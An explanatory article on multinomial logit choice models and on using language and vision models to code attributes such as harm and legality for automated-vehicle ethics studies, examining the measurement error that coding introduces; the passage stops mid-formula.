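# Using language and vision models to code situations for choice models, and the measurement error that results

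## What is a choice model, and why do rich situations have to be coded?

A choice model is a statistical model of how people choose among a limited set of options. It describes each option by a few attributes, such as the price of a train ticket or the harm an action would do. Each attribute has a weight, which is a number for how strongly it attracts people to an option or deters them. Transport planners use choice models to forecast how many people will take a new railway line, and health economists use them to study which treatments people prefer. Some researchers now apply them to moral decisions, including what an automated vehicle should do when every available manoeuvre has a drawback.

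To estimate the weights, a researcher needs a number for every attribute of every option. Researchers who write the options themselves already have those numbers. A news story, a photograph or a clip from a dashboard camera comes without them, so someone has to decide how much harm the situation involves and whether anyone is breaking the law. Social scientists call this coding. Human readers have traditionally done it, and language and vision models (AI systems that take in text and images) now do it too, much faster. Their mistakes enter the choice model as if they were facts about the situation, and can distort the weights.

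### From attributes to a probability

I will use one example throughout. An automated car is following a cyclist down a two-lane street with a solid centre line. The door of a parked van swings open, and the cyclist swerves out in front of the car. The car can brake hard and stay in its lane, or it can cross the solid line and go round. Braking is legal, but a taxi is close behind and may run into the back of the car. Crossing avoids the taxi, but it breaks a traffic rule and takes the car close past the cyclist at some speed. Nobody is likely to die either way. *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (Suryana, Calvert and colleagues, 2025) is an interview study about which moral aspects a vehicle should consider when it plans everyday manoeuvres like this one.

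A choice model starts by giving each option *i* a utility, V(i), which is a weighted sum of the option's attributes:

V(i) = β₁x₁(i) + β₂x₂(i) + … + βₖxₖ(i)

Here each x is the value of an attribute and each β is its weight. Suppose only physical harm (x₁) and law-breaking (x₂) matter, and each is scored from 0 (none) to 3 (worst). Braking risks a minor injury, so it scores 1 on harm and 0 on law-breaking. Crossing scores 0 on harm and 1 on law-breaking. With invented weights of β₁ = −1.0 and β₂ = −0.6, V(brake) is −1.0 and V(cross) is −0.6.

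If utility settled the matter, everyone would cross. Real choices are messier. TFResource's *Utility-based Choice Theory*, a chapter of an online course in transport modelling, notes that people who look identical on paper and face the same options still choose differently, and that one person's choice can vary from day to day. Choice modellers therefore add a random term:

U(i) = V(i) + ε(i)

The person picks the option with the highest U, while the analyst can see only V. The term ε holds everything the analyst missed, including attributes left out of the model and errors in measuring the ones left in. If the ε terms are independent across options and all follow the same Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail), the probability of choosing option *i* comes out as

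P(i) = exp(V(i)) / [exp(V(1)) + exp(V(2)) + … + exp(V(J))]

where J is the number of options. This is the multinomial logit. For the car, P(cross) = exp(−0.6) / [exp(−0.6) + exp(−1.0)] = 0.549 / (0.549 + 0.368), or about 0.60. The model predicts that 60% of people would have the car cross the line.

To estimate the weights from people's choices, an analyst searches for the weights that would have made the observed choices most probable (maximum likelihood estimation). The usual version of this method takes the x values as given, so it doesn't check whether the harm should have been coded as 1.

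The economist Daniel McFadden set out the approach in *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (1972). Logit formulas already existed, and psychologists had long treated choice as probabilistic. According to the Nobel Prize (2000) committee, McFadden's new contribution was to derive the model from an economic theory in which each person chooses deterministically and the randomness represents what the analyst doesn't know. He then tested it on BART, the San Francisco Bay Area's rail system, before it opened. The official forecast gave BART about 15% of work trips. McFadden's team forecast 6.3%, and the observed share in 1975 was 6.2%. McFadden later wrote in Access Magazine that the team was to some extent "right for the wrong reasons" because it had overestimated how far people would walk to a station and how many would still take the bus. So a choice model can predict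 the total well even when some of what it implies about people's preferences is wrong.

### What a weight means

Adding the same amount to every option's utility doesn't change the choice probabilities, because it multiplies the top and bottom of the formula by the same factor. In TFResource's *The Multinomial Logit Model*, travel modes with utilities of −0.5, −1.5 and −3.0 have probabilities of 0.690, 0.254 and 0.057, and adding 1 to each utility leaves those probabilities unchanged. Only differences between options affect the probabilities, so if both manoeuvres frighten the cyclist equally, the fright doesn't affect the predicted choice, however much people care about it.

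The overall size of the weights is also partly arbitrary. If every β and the spread of ε are doubled, each person still makes the same choice. The logit therefore fixes the spread at a standard value, so an estimated weight reflects both how much people care about the attribute and how much factors outside the model affect their choices. As Hess and Train (2017) describe, people whose choices depend heavily on outside factors have smaller weights on all the attributes in the model.

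Ratios of weights don't have this problem, because the common scale cancels. In the invented example, β₁/β₂ is about 1.7, so one step of harm counts as much as 1.7 steps of law-breaking. Economists use these ratios to put a price on time. *Random utility model and the multinomial logit model*, a guide to a statistical package, analyses Canadian travel data in which a minute on the train has a weight of −0.0110 and a dollar of cost has a weight of −0.0285. Dividing the first weight by the second and multiplying by 60 gives about 23 Canadian dollars an hour.

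The logit also has the well-known restriction that the ratio of any two options' probabilities stays the same whatever other options are available. If the car is given a third option, crossing the line by ten centimetres more, the formula lowers the probabilities of braking and of the original crossing by the same proportion, though nearly all of the new option's probability should come from the original crossing. McFadden and others built more flexible models for such cases, but the plain logit remains common because it is easy to estimate and interpret.

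### An ethical goal function for automated vehicles

If weights can describe how people trade off harm against legality, an engineer could in principle program an automated vehicle to use them. The vehicle would then have an ethical goal function, which is a weighted sum of morally relevant attributes that an automated system uses to rank its options. Reed (2021) called on government bodies to define such functions for automated vehicles, and expected them to differ between regions and change over time.

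A Dutch group has gone furthest towards estimating one, and began by choosing the attributes. In *A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles*, Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues (2025) drew up a list of attributes from biomedical ethics and moral psychology. They then showed traffic scenarios to 100 participants, who rated how relevant each attribute was from 1 to 5. Half the scenarios were critical, with lives at stake, and half were ordinary driving. In the critical scenarios, participants rated physical harm highest (4.61) and social utility, such as a person's profession, lowest (1.86). They rated the legality of the car's action less relevant in critical scenarios (2.42) than in ordinary ones (3.07). Participants could also suggest attributes, which led the researchers to add environmental harm and energy efficiency.

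Relevance ratings give little information about trade-offs, so the next study had people choose between actions. Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025), in *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*, recruited 89 people on a university campus, 78% of them students, and analysed the answers of the 87 who passed the attention checks. Each saw 24 choice tasks from a pool of 30. Each task described two possible vehicle actions in words, giving each action's level on six attributes, and offered "no action" as a third option.

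The researchers expected people to avoid severe physical harm whatever else was at stake, so they never mixed severe and mild harm within one task. Their goal function therefore has two stages. If one option is in the lower harm group (no harm or minor injury) and the other is in the higher group (severe injury or death), the vehicle takes the less harmful one. If both are in the same group, a logit model determines the choice, with one set of weights for critical situations and another for the rest. The harm rule is based on a pilot with ten people, and no task in the main experiment could have contradicted it.

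The table lists the six attributes and how much utility changes between the ends of each scale in the non-critical tasks. These changes are calculated from the weights that Gros and colleagues report.

| Attribute | From | To | Change in utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | No harm | Minor injury | −1.12 |
| Psychological harm | No distress | Severe trauma | −2.01 |
| Moral responsibility of the person harmed | Fully responsible | Victim of external factors | −0.68 |
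| Fair innings (how much of a life the person has had) | Aged 80 or over | Child | −0.32 |
| Legality of the vehicle's action | Fully legal | Severe violation | −1.01 |
| Environmental harm | Minimal | High impact | −0.66 |

Ratios between weights matter when comparing the two sets. Relative to responsibility, legality counts about twice as much in everyday driving tasks as in critical ones. The penalty for a severe violation is 1.87 in critical tasks and 1.01 in everyday ones. The penalty for harming someone with no responsibility for the danger, instead of someone fully responsible, falls further, from 1.89 to 0.49. Looking only at the legality penalties would suggest that people care less about the law when little is at stake. These are point estimates, and some are imprecise.

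The researchers pruned the model to about 14 parameters for each kind of task, because many of the estimates could not be separated from one another, and tested it on choices held back from the estimation. Leaving out the few "no action" answers, it predicted the action participants chose 63.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Part of the shortfall probably comes from disagreement among participants, since no single set of weights can match people who choose differently in the same situation. Their agreement was low, at 0.29 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

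A more basic doubt is whether a weighted sum can represent moral decisions. In *Towards machine learning for moral choice analysis in health economics*, Smeele, Chorus and colleagues (2023) warn that these decisions often rely on heuristics, emotions and convictions about rights, which conventional choice models leave out, and that ignoring this could misguide policy. They consider machine learning promising, partly because it can use text and images as well as recorded choices.

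### Designed situations and found ones

In the campus experiment, design software assigned the levels of harm and participants read them on the screen, so nobody had to work out how much harm an option involved. The same holds on a far larger scale for the Moral Machine, an online platform that shows visitors random dilemmas in which a car with failed brakes must hit one group or another. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) reports 18,254,285 pairwise choices by 1,303,778 people. The software that drew each dilemma already had a record of who was in it, so listing the characters took no extra work.

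Even there, the data do not record the moral attribute. In the earlier study, Gros and colleagues point out that people may favour a child because a child is more vulnerable or because a child has had fewer years of life, and the label "child" does not separate these two reasons.

Designed situations are tidy but less realistic. Participants in the campus pilot found it incoherent that someone could die in a scenario with little psychological harm, so the researchers had to restrict which levels could be combined. In the main study, one participant said, "I'd be more confident if I could see the situation." A video would let people see it, but would not come with a list of attribute levels.

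The goal function in the earlier study, U(x) = Σ wᵢuᵢ(Aᵢ(x)), already includes the missing step as Aᵢ(x), the value of attribute *i* in the state of the world x. The function uᵢ converts this value into utility, and wᵢ is the attribute's weight. In an experiment, the researcher specifies Aᵢ(x) directly. With a narrative, a photograph or a traffic scene, a coder has to infer it from x.

The cyclist scene shows how much that inference can affect the result. Suppose that braking causes a minor injury and crossing causes none, and that the two options are otherwise equal except for the solid line. On the legality scale of Gros and colleagues, briefly entering a bus lane to avoid an obstacle is a minor infraction, and driving on the wrong side of the road to avoid one is a severe violation. Crossing a solid line to get around a cyclist resembles both. With the non-critical weights and without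 the model's constants, the probability of crossing is 63% if a coder calls it minor and 53% if a coder calls it severe. If the second coder also judges that the close pass would cause the cyclist moderate distress, whereas braking would cause low distress, the probability falls to 44% and the goal function switches from crossing to braking, even though the scene is the same. The weights for distress at those levels are imprecise, but a vehicle would have to use some number.

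People can do this coding, and for a few dozen scenes they probably should, but the work grows with every scene, option, attribute and coder. The campus experiment had 30 tasks with two actions and six attributes, or 360 values in all. Ten thousand dashcam clips with two manoeuvres each, coded on the same six attributes by two people to check their agreement, would need 240,000 judgements. At half a minute each, that is 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work, not counting the time to train the coders and settle their disagreements. Research teams take shortcuts on much smaller jobs. In Smeele and colleagues' literature review of 277 papers, one author extracted the data and the others cross-checked about a tenth.

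A vehicle in traffic cannot use human coders. When participants asked for more context, such as the weather or how certain the outcomes were, Gros and colleagues replied that the vehicle would account for these when estimating the attributes. The vehicle would also have to determine in real time whether a situation was critical, because that decides which set of weights to apply.

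## How does a model turn a text or an image into attribute values?

A person or a model codes a situation by filling in a table with one row for each option and one column for each attribute. The choice model receives no other information about the situation. Even when a language or vision model fills in the table, the researcher makes most of the decisions that determine the numbers, and has to make them before coding starts.

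### Coding the cyclist scene

To code the cyclist scene on the six attributes that Gros and colleagues used, a researcher first writes a codebook that gives each attribute a definition, a scale and rules. An entry for physical harm might read: "The worst injury that this manoeuvre is more likely than not to cause to anyone, inside or outside the car. 0 = none, 1 = minor, 2 = severe, 3 = fatal. Answer 'unknown' if the description does not let you tell."

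Nearly every phrase in that entry prevents a disagreement between coders. "Anyone" includes the people in the taxi, whom a coder watching the cyclist could easily forget. "More likely than not" covers the uncertainty about whether the taxi will hit the car. Without that rule, coders who understood the scene correctly would still disagree. One would score braking 1 because a minor injury could follow, another would score it 0 because the taxi will probably stop in time, and a third might record 0.5 as an expected value. With the invented weights from the previous section (−1.0 for a step of harm and −0.6 for a step of law-breaking), the predicted share of people who would cross the line is 60% if braking scores 1, 35% if it scores 0 and 48% if it scores 0.5. The entry should also specify whether harm means the actual risk or the risk people perceived, which is the subject of the next section.

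If harm enters the choice model as a single number from 0 to 3, it gets a single weight, which also means assuming that going from no injury to a minor one lowers utility as much as going from a severe injury to death. Hardly anyone would accept that. The researcher can give each level its own weight instead, but this takes more data, and the weights for levels that rarely occur will be very imprecise.

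A program then sends the model the codebook entry and one situation, names the option to code and asks for a value. Asking also for the words or the part of the picture that support the value helps a person check the answer quickly. The prompt should leave out what people chose, because a coder who knows that most people crossed the line may judge crossing to be less dangerous than it looked. Asking about one attribute at a time makes one answer less likely to influence the next, but coding six attributes for two manoeuvres in each of 10,000 clips then takes 120,000 queries.

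The layout of the answer options can also affect a model's answer. In *Seeing Like a Shopper*, Kim, Baek and Lee (2026) had vision-language models pick products from pictures of shelves. They report that a single answer reflects the product's position and letter label as well as the product itself. Those models were choosing products, not coding attributes, but a codebook question with options A to D could have the same problem. Shuffling the options between queries would show whether it does.

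The program also has to extract a value from each reply, and some replies contain none. Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Morality is Contextual*, asked three open models to judge short moral scenarios with one of three words: "Support", "Blame" or "Neutral". The largest, Qwen3-Next-80B, always did so. Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, gave no permitted answer in 20% to 55% of cases, depending on the prompt. It failed on at least 94% of the euthanasia scenarios with four of the five prompts, but on at most 28% of the stealing scenarios with any prompt. Dropping the failed rows would therefore have removed nearly all the euthanasia scenarios under those four prompts and kept most of the stealing ones. Larger models may rarely fail this way, but counting the failures for each type of situation takes very little effort.

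A reply can also be in the right format and say "unknown". If the camera shows the cyclist only from behind, their age is anybody's guess. Several treatments are possible, and they give different data:

- The program stores the blank as 0. If 0 is the bottom of the age scale, every cyclist of unknown age becomes someone of 80 or over.
- The researcher drops the scene. The remaining scenes are the ones that were easy to see, which probably means too much daylight and slow traffic.
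- The researcher fills in the average age, which treats a guess as a measurement. An extra column marking the value as unknown, with its own weight, makes this a little safer.
- The researcher asks for a probability for each level instead of a single label, an approach that a later section takes up.

"Unknown" is also different from "not applicable". If crossing the line hurts nobody, there is no harmed person to have an age.

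The table below codes the scene on all six attributes and notes where two careful coders could differ.

| Attribute | Brake | Cross the line | Possible disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | None or minor injury | None | Does an injury count if the taxi may stop in time? |
| Psychological harm | Low distress | Low or moderate distress | How frightening is a close pass? |
| Moral responsibility of the person harmed | Anywhere on the scale | Victim of external factors | Who is hurt if the taxi hits the car? |
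| Fair innings | Unknown | Unknown or not applicable | Should the coder guess an age from clothes and posture? |
| Legality of the vehicle's action | Fully legal | Minor or severe violation | Is crossing a solid line the same as driving on the wrong side? |
| Environmental harm | Minimal | Minimal | Probably none |

Responsibility is the hardest of these to code, because the attribute is defined for a single harmed person. If the taxi runs into the car, the injured person could be the taxi driver, who was following too closely, or a passenger in the back, who did nothing to cause the crash. With the everyday weights of Gros and colleagues, the coder's guess about who is sitting where in the taxi can count for more than half as much as the injury.

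Once the table is complete, the researcher adds a column for the option that people chose and estimates the logit. A value that two coders argued over then looks the same in the data as one that was obvious.

### Attributes from theory and attributes from a model

Most of the six attributes above came from theory. Taking attributes from theory fixes them before anyone makes a choice and lets researchers compare weights across studies. But a theory can miss what decides the choice in a particular scene, such as whether the cyclist has seen the car. A language model can read the situations and propose attributes found in them. How much to trust its proposals depends partly on what else was in its input.

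Morlat and colleagues built a system of this kind, called COMETH. They wrote 300 short scenarios with help from GPT-4, 50 for each of six core actions: euthanasia, killing to protect someone, lying to support someone, lying out of self-interest, stealing, and joining an illegal protest. They then asked 101 participants whether each act deserved blame, support or neither. Each participant judged 50 scenarios, so each scenario received about 17 judgments.

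COMETH first uses a language model to reduce each scenario to its bare action, such as "to steal", and then an algorithm sorts the scenarios by action. The language model was unnecessary for these scenarios, because sorting the original sentences matched the six intended groups more closely (0.98 on an index where 1 is a perfect match) than sorting the best of the models' summaries (0.90). Morlat and colleagues caution that their scenarios are worded very uniformly, so the summaries might still help with messier text.

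Within each action, another algorithm groups the scenarios that people judged alike, without using the scenarios' wording. It compares a scenario's shares of blame, neutral and support with those of the existing groups, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure that is zero when two distributions are identical. The scenario joins the closest group if the divergence is within 0.12, and otherwise starts a new one. The algorithm also merges groups that become nearly identical. This produced four to six groups for each action.

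The language model is used again to explain the groups. Given the scenarios sorted by group, it proposes five features for each group that several of its scenarios should share and the other groups should lack. The prompt specifies short descriptive phrases without moral terms. For stealing, the features included "Urgent need", "During disaster" and "Food for family". The same model then marks each feature as present (1) or absent (0) in every scenario.

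Finally, a statistical model learns a weight for each feature and uses these weights to score how well a scenario's features fit each group's usual profile. It converts the scores into probabilities with the same exponential formula as the logit. COMETH then predicts the most common judgment in the most probable group.

In COMETH, the weight on "Urgent need" measures how much that feature counts in sorting a theft into one group or another. COMETH looks a lot like a choice model, but its weights don't measure utility. The participants judged single acts and never chose between options, so using these features in a choice model would require collecting choices and estimating new weights.

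The human judgments also enter at nearly every stage. They define the groups that the language model compares to find features, and the final weights come from predicting those groups. Only the initial sorting by action and the marking of features as present or absent work from the text alone, and even the marking uses a list that depends on the judgments. Morlat and colleagues tested the weights by holding out two scenarios at a time, but as they describe the procedure, they had already used all the scenarios to form the groups and the feature list. This probably makes the results look somewhat better than they would be on new scenarios. Picking attributes after looking at which options people chose would be the equivalent in a choice study. This is a reasonable way to explore, as long as the test uses situations that played no part in picking the attributes.

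COMETH matched the majority judgment in about 60% of scenarios, compared with about 30% when the researchers asked the same models for a judgment directly. The researchers seem to have counted unusable replies as wrong in the 30% figure, which lowers the smaller models' scores. Qwen always gave a usable reply, and its score rose from 44–46% to 57–63%, a real improvement but much less than a doubling.

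That improvement was uneven across actions. With Qwen, COMETH did far better than direct prompting on euthanasia (62–76%, against 10–24%), and on stealing and killing to protect. It did worse on protests and on both kinds of lying, scoring 30–40% on lying to support someone, against 56–60% for direct prompting. COMETH also had an advantage in this comparison because it had learned from this survey's judgments, whereas the prompted models had no examples. The result is decent evidence that human judgments help to predict other human judgments, but weaker evidence that the model coded the features correctly.

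Some of the published codings clearly have no support in the scenario text. One scenario reads, "A farmer shoots a stranger walking toward his barn late at night." The model marked "Armed attacker" as present, though the sentence mentions neither a weapon in the stranger's hands nor an attack. In another, a father steals food for his starving children. The model marked the food as coming from neighbours, warehouses, a fruit stall and a cafeteria, though the sentence gives no source. Morlat and colleagues present this second set of codings as consistent with what a person would do, which seems generous. Requiring the model to quote its evidence would probably have caught these errors. The researchers also tried features that they had assigned by hand when they wrote the scenarios. These worked well for euthanasia and protests but less well for other actions.

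COMETH's language model could compare groups of scenarios that people had judged differently, which gave it a strong hint. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) gave six models one scenario at a time, without such a hint. They asked the models to list the morally relevant features, divide 100 points of importance among them, explain why each mattered, reach a judgment and say what further information would help. Lay people answered the same questions, and several hundred other people compared the answers in pairs.

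Kilov and colleagues had raters compare six models with lay respondents at picking out the relevant features of a scenario. On 12 scenarios from published research, the raters preferred four of the models to the lay respondents. The best model, GPT-4o, would win an estimated 58% or so of comparisons. The researchers then wrote 12 new scenarios with less morally loaded wording and some irrelevant details. On these, no model beat the lay respondents and three did worse, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which won about 41% of comparisons. Professional philosophers did no better than lay people.

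This reversal calls for caution because the models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones may well do better. The scenarios, the human answers and the raters also all changed between the two experiments, and the researchers used only the best human answer to each scenario. A list of features that raters prefer is also not necessarily correct. Even so, a news story or a dashcam clip is much more like the second set of scenarios than the first, because most of what it contains is irrelevant. With a codebook of fixed attributes, the model doesn't have to decide what matters, which is where the weaker models fell behind.

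A researcher should keep the points of importance out of the table, because the choice model should estimate how much each attribute counts from people's choices. For the attributes themselves, a sensible compromise would be to let a language or vision model propose some from one batch of situations, have people prune and define them, and then freeze the codebook before coding the rest.

### Three ways to get attributes out of an image

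There is more than one way to code images, and the methods differ in how much a reader can learn from the resulting weights. The best evidence comes from transport research, particularly a Dutch dataset about where people would like to live. This dataset lets us compare methods on the same choices, although it doesn't concern morality.

Van Cranenburgh and Garrido-Valenzuela (2025), in *Computer vision-enriched discrete choice models, with an application to residential location choice*, asked 800 people in the Netherlands to imagine moving house. Each made 15 choices between two neighbourhoods, described by a monthly housing cost, a commuting time and a photograph of the street. The researchers then put the photograph directly into the choice model. A neural network turns it into 1,000 numbers, z₁ to z₁₀₀₀, and each of these has a weight:

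U = β_cost × cost + β_time × time + β₁z₁ + … + β₁₀₀₀z₁₀₀₀ + ε

(The full model also has a term for the month the photograph was taken.) The network had already learned to recognise everyday objects. The researchers then adjusted its 86 million parameters, together with the weights of the logit, to predict the choices better. The choices themselves therefore shape the 1,000 numbers, without a codebook or a separate coding step.

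The weights on cost and time can still be interpreted. The estimated value of an hour off each commute is about €217 a month without the photographs and about €228 with them. The estimates are close because the researchers paired photographs with costs and times at random. Nobody can say what the 1,000 image weights mean, so to get some idea of what the network had learned, the researchers looked at the photographs with the highest and lowest predicted utility. The highest-scoring streets were leafy and spacious, often with water, and the lowest-scoring were cramped and grey.

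This suits a study focused mainly on cost and time, but it suits an ethical goal function badly because harm and legality would be part of the image. A network trained on dashcam clips might correctly predict that most people would cross the line, but still not produce a weight for harm. An engineer couldn't easily tell whether the network had responded to the danger to the cyclist or to the weather.

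Measuring named objects avoids this. In a 2024 master's thesis at Delft, *Impacts of Micro-Scale Built Environment Features on Residential Location Choice*, Yan used the same choices but first ran segmentation software on the photographs. The software divided each photograph into regions and labelled each region with one of 23 categories, such as trees, sky, cars and bus stops. Yan counted the objects in some categories and measured the share of the picture that others took up. These numbers went into the logit as ordinary attributes, so each weight applies to a named category.

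The attribute's name is accurate only if the software labels the photographs correctly. Yan checked 400 of the 7,653 photographs by hand. The software had found the right number of countable objects in 72.8% of them. In 76.9%, it had mislabelled less than a tenth of the picture in the categories measured by area. These are rough estimates, and the check on counts compared totals, so missing a bicycle and wrongly detecting a bus stop would cancel out.

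The software found bus stops in 1,254 photographs, but in the hand-checked sample most of them were clutter that even a person would struggle to name. The estimated weight on bus stops is negative and statistically significant, and mostly reflects a dislike of visual mess. Anyone who read only the table of weights would conclude instead that people don't want to live near a bus stop. The software mislabelled the clutter partly because it had no "unknown" category. In over 99% of the photographs, it labelled more than 99% of the pixels, so whatever it couldn't recognise went into one of the existing categories.

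Van Cranenburgh and Garrido-Valenzuela (2026) followed up on the same choices in *A utility-based spatial analysis of residential street-level conditions*, comparing two kinds of segmentation with their earlier network. One recognises 19 fixed street categories, and the other searches for whatever the researcher types in, such as "waste bin". The table shows how well each model predicted 1,948 choices that the researchers had held back. The log-likelihood is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that a model gave to the options people chose, so a figure closer to zero is better. The next column converts it into an average probability per choice (a geometric mean).

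| What the choice model uses from the photograph | Parameters | Log-likelihood | Average probability of the chosen option | Image weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | −1,193.7 | 54.2% | None |
| Fixed categories | 11 | −1,166.7 | 54.9% | Named |
| Typed-in categories | 16 | −1,154.8 | 55.3% | Named |
| 1,000 learned numbers | 86 million | −1,137.6 | 55.8% | No stated meaning |

All the differences are small because cost and time account for most of the predictive power. Typed-in categories achieve about 70% of the learned numbers' improvement in log-likelihood, with 16 parameters that a person can read. The smaller improvement seems worth accepting for anyone who wants to know *why* people choose as they do.

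Those weights need to be read with care. The shares of a picture add up to 100%, so more of one thing means less of another. The weight of 2.36 on trees therefore describes the effect of trees replacing road or fence, whose weights the researchers had set to zero after finding no significant effect. A weight can also depend on how the researcher defines the categories. The software kept confusing waste bins with transformer houses, the small buildings that hold electrical equipment, so van Cranenburgh and Garrido-Valenzuela merged the two into one category, which has a strongly negative weight. Yan's dustbin category has a positive weight, which Yan attributes to convenience. The two categories are not quite the same, but the studies used the same choices and much the same software, and they give opposite indications of whether people mind a bin outside the window. Both studies also removed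 insignificant attributes one by one, which tends to make the remaining weights look more certain than they are.

For the cyclist scene, a researcher could use segmentation to count the people in view and check whether the car's wheels are over the line. Segmentation wouldn't show who was to blame for the swerve, because responsibility is not an object in the picture. The researcher would need a further rule to infer moral attributes from the objects.

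A vision-language model doesn't need that rule, because it can answer the codebook's questions about an image directly, as a language model does for text. A researcher can ask how responsible the cyclist is for the danger, get a score, and label the weight on that score "responsibility". Readers may then assume that the weight reflects only responsibility, although the score could also depend on how the picture was taken.

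*Visual Input and Its Framing Undermine the Stability of Attribute-based Descriptions* (Wang, Larson and colleagues, 2026) found this kind of dependence in a simpler setting. The researchers asked seven models for adjectives describing 30 breeds of cat and dog and eight kinds of food, giving either the name or a photograph. The photograph should have made no difference, because the question was about the breed or food in general and the researchers kept only photographs that every model had identified correctly. But the share of physical terms among the most frequent adjectives for animals rose from 16.7% with names to 32.8% with photographs. For food, the share of terms about taste, texture and the like fell from 83.6% to 73.2%.

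The framing of the photograph also affected the descriptions. Close views of the subject and wider shots of it in a setting produced significantly different descriptions in 41.4% of comparisons for animals and 71.4% for food. The effects varied by model. With Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, for example, adding a photograph mostly lowered the share of physical terms for animals.

Listing adjectives about pets and snacks is very different from scoring harm, and a model that codes traffic scenes *should* respond to what is in the picture. The finding matters when two pictures show the same event. A dashcam just behind the cyclist and a camera on a nearby roof record the same swerve, but the cyclist fills the first picture and is small in the second. If the harm scores differ, they depend partly on the camera's viewpoint. A researcher could test for this by coding a few events from two viewpoints.

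Wang and colleagues suggest splitting the task, so that the model first identifies what is in the picture and then describes it from the name alone. In a traffic study, the model could write a factual account of the scene and then use only that account to answer the codebook's questions. A person could check the account without watching the clip repeatedly, but any mistake in it would carry over into every attribute.

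None of these image studies tests how well a model judges the age or vulnerability of people in a driving scene, both of which matter to the goal function of Gros and colleagues. Yan's software counted people, but the thesis doesn't report its accuracy for them separately, and the photographs were taken from the side of the street rather than along it. A team coding dashcam clips would have to test how well its model codes these attributes on its own footage.

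## Should a coded attribute record the facts or what people perceived?

The error in a coded attribute is its departure from the correct value. That value could be the facts of the situation, what the people choosing believed about it, or what a careful coder would record by following the codebook. These often agree, but when they don't, a code can match one and be badly wrong by another, so a researcher has to choose which one to use before measuring any error.

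### One scene, three correct answers

Suppose the cyclist scene comes from a car with front and rear cameras, and a group of people watched the footage and said whether the car should have braked or crossed the line. An engineer calculates from the taxi's speed and distance that, if the car braked, the taxi had a 30% chance of hitting it and causing a minor injury. A minor injury is 1 on the scale from 0 to 3, so the expected harm of braking is 0.3. The viewers saw the taxi filling the rear window and assumed a collision was certain, so they believed the harm was 1. The codebook entry in the previous section records the worst injury that braking is "more likely than not" to cause. A 30% chance is too low to meet that standard, so the codebook value is 0.

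The table shows the error in each possible coding of braking and the share of viewers who would want the car to cross under that coding. The shares are calculated with the invented weights from earlier (−1.0 for a step of harm and −0.6 for a step of law-breaking).

| Coded harm of braking | Error against the facts | Error against viewers' beliefs | Error against the codebook | Predicted share for crossing |
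|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.3 | −1 | 0 | 35% |
| 0.3 | 0 | −0.7 | +0.3 | 43% |
| 1 | +0.7 | 0 | +1 | 60% |

A coder model that returns 0 has followed its instructions, and comparing its output with that of trained human coders would reveal no error. The choice model would still be very inaccurate, because the viewers were reacting to a crash they expected.

For a decision, the relevant fact is the risk at the moment of choosing. If the taxi did stop in time, braking hurt nobody, but neither the viewers nor the car could have predicted that for certain. Some attributes, such as how responsible the cyclist was, have no such fact to measure, so the codebook may be the only standard for them. For psychological harm, the fact is itself a perception, but the cyclist's rather than the viewers'.

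The facts and people's perceptions mostly coincide in designed experiments like the campus study, but they differ in real situations. People can respond only to what they think is true, so a model meant to explain their choices should use their beliefs, while a model that decides whether a vehicle should brake should use the actual risk. Economists make a similar distinction. *Welfare calculations in discrete choice models when anticipated and experienced attributes differ* (Train, 2015) shows how to calculate what consumers lose when a product lacks the attributes they expected, as after false advertising. The expected attributes explain why they bought the product, but how well off they are afterward depends on its actual attributes.

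### Coding when it is acceptable to break a rule

The most direct evidence on moral judgments comes from *Neuro-Symbolic Models of Human Moral Judgment* (Kwon, Tenenbaum and Levine, 2024), which used GPT-4 to code 148 short scenarios in which someone may be breaking a rule. In one group, a stranger offers a man money to damage his neighbour's property. In another, someone skips a queue, for instance because they are about to throw up. In the rest, a child at a summer camp cannonballs into the pool despite a ban, in one case to escape a bee. Many people had judged each scenario, and the outcome to predict was the share who found the act acceptable.

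Kwon and colleagues combined GPT-4 with a simpler, readable model in three ways:

- GPT-4 read all the scenarios of one kind, listed the features that mattered and chose an answer format for each. It then coded each scenario in a separate chat, and a linear regression learned how the values predicted people's judgments.
- The features came from earlier work in moral psychology, such as whether the splash would ruin the children's art. GPT-4 supplied only the values, and a regression again learned the weights.
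- GPT-4 coded the same theory-based features, but the values went into existing cognitive models of how people make these judgments. The pool scenarios had no such model, so they kept the regression.

For Hank, the cognitive model is a logit with two attributes, the money on offer and the cost of repairing the damage:

P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + exp(−γ(offer − β × cost)))

β is the weight of a dollar of damage relative to a dollar offered, and γ is how sharply judgments respond to the difference. For comparison, Kwon and colleagues also ran the theory-driven models on people's estimates of the features, and prompted GPT-4 for judgments directly.

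| Who codes, and what makes the prediction | F1 | Accuracy | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coding; GPT-4 judges directly | 83.2 | 84.3% | 0.29 |
| GPT-4 codes its own features; regression | 83.6 | 83.3% | 0.10 |
| GPT-4 codes theory-based features; regression | 84.3 | 84.1% | 0.10 |
| GPT-4 codes theory-based features; cognitive models | 84.3 | 84.1% | 0.11 |
| People code theory-based features; cognitive models | 88.3 | 88.1% | 0.08 |

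Coding the features gained almost nothing over asking GPT-4 directly on F1 and accuracy, which both score yes-or-no verdicts, with 100 as perfect. It did reduce the mean absolute error, the average gap between the predicted and actual share of people who accepted the act. GPT-4's direct verdicts were probably close to a plain yes or no on scenarios that divided people. As with COMETH, the regressions also had the advantage of learning from people's judgments.

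People's estimates of the features gave the best predictions. They beat GPT-4's estimates by four points of accuracy, or about six scenarios out of 148, which alone is weak evidence that people's estimates predict better.

A second experiment has a wider gap. It concerns a lake where anglers could switch to a more powerful hook. One person switching makes little difference, but if too many do, the fish die out. The cognitive model supposes that people ask what would happen if everyone who wanted to switch did so:

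P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + exp(τ(U(0) − U(n)) + β))

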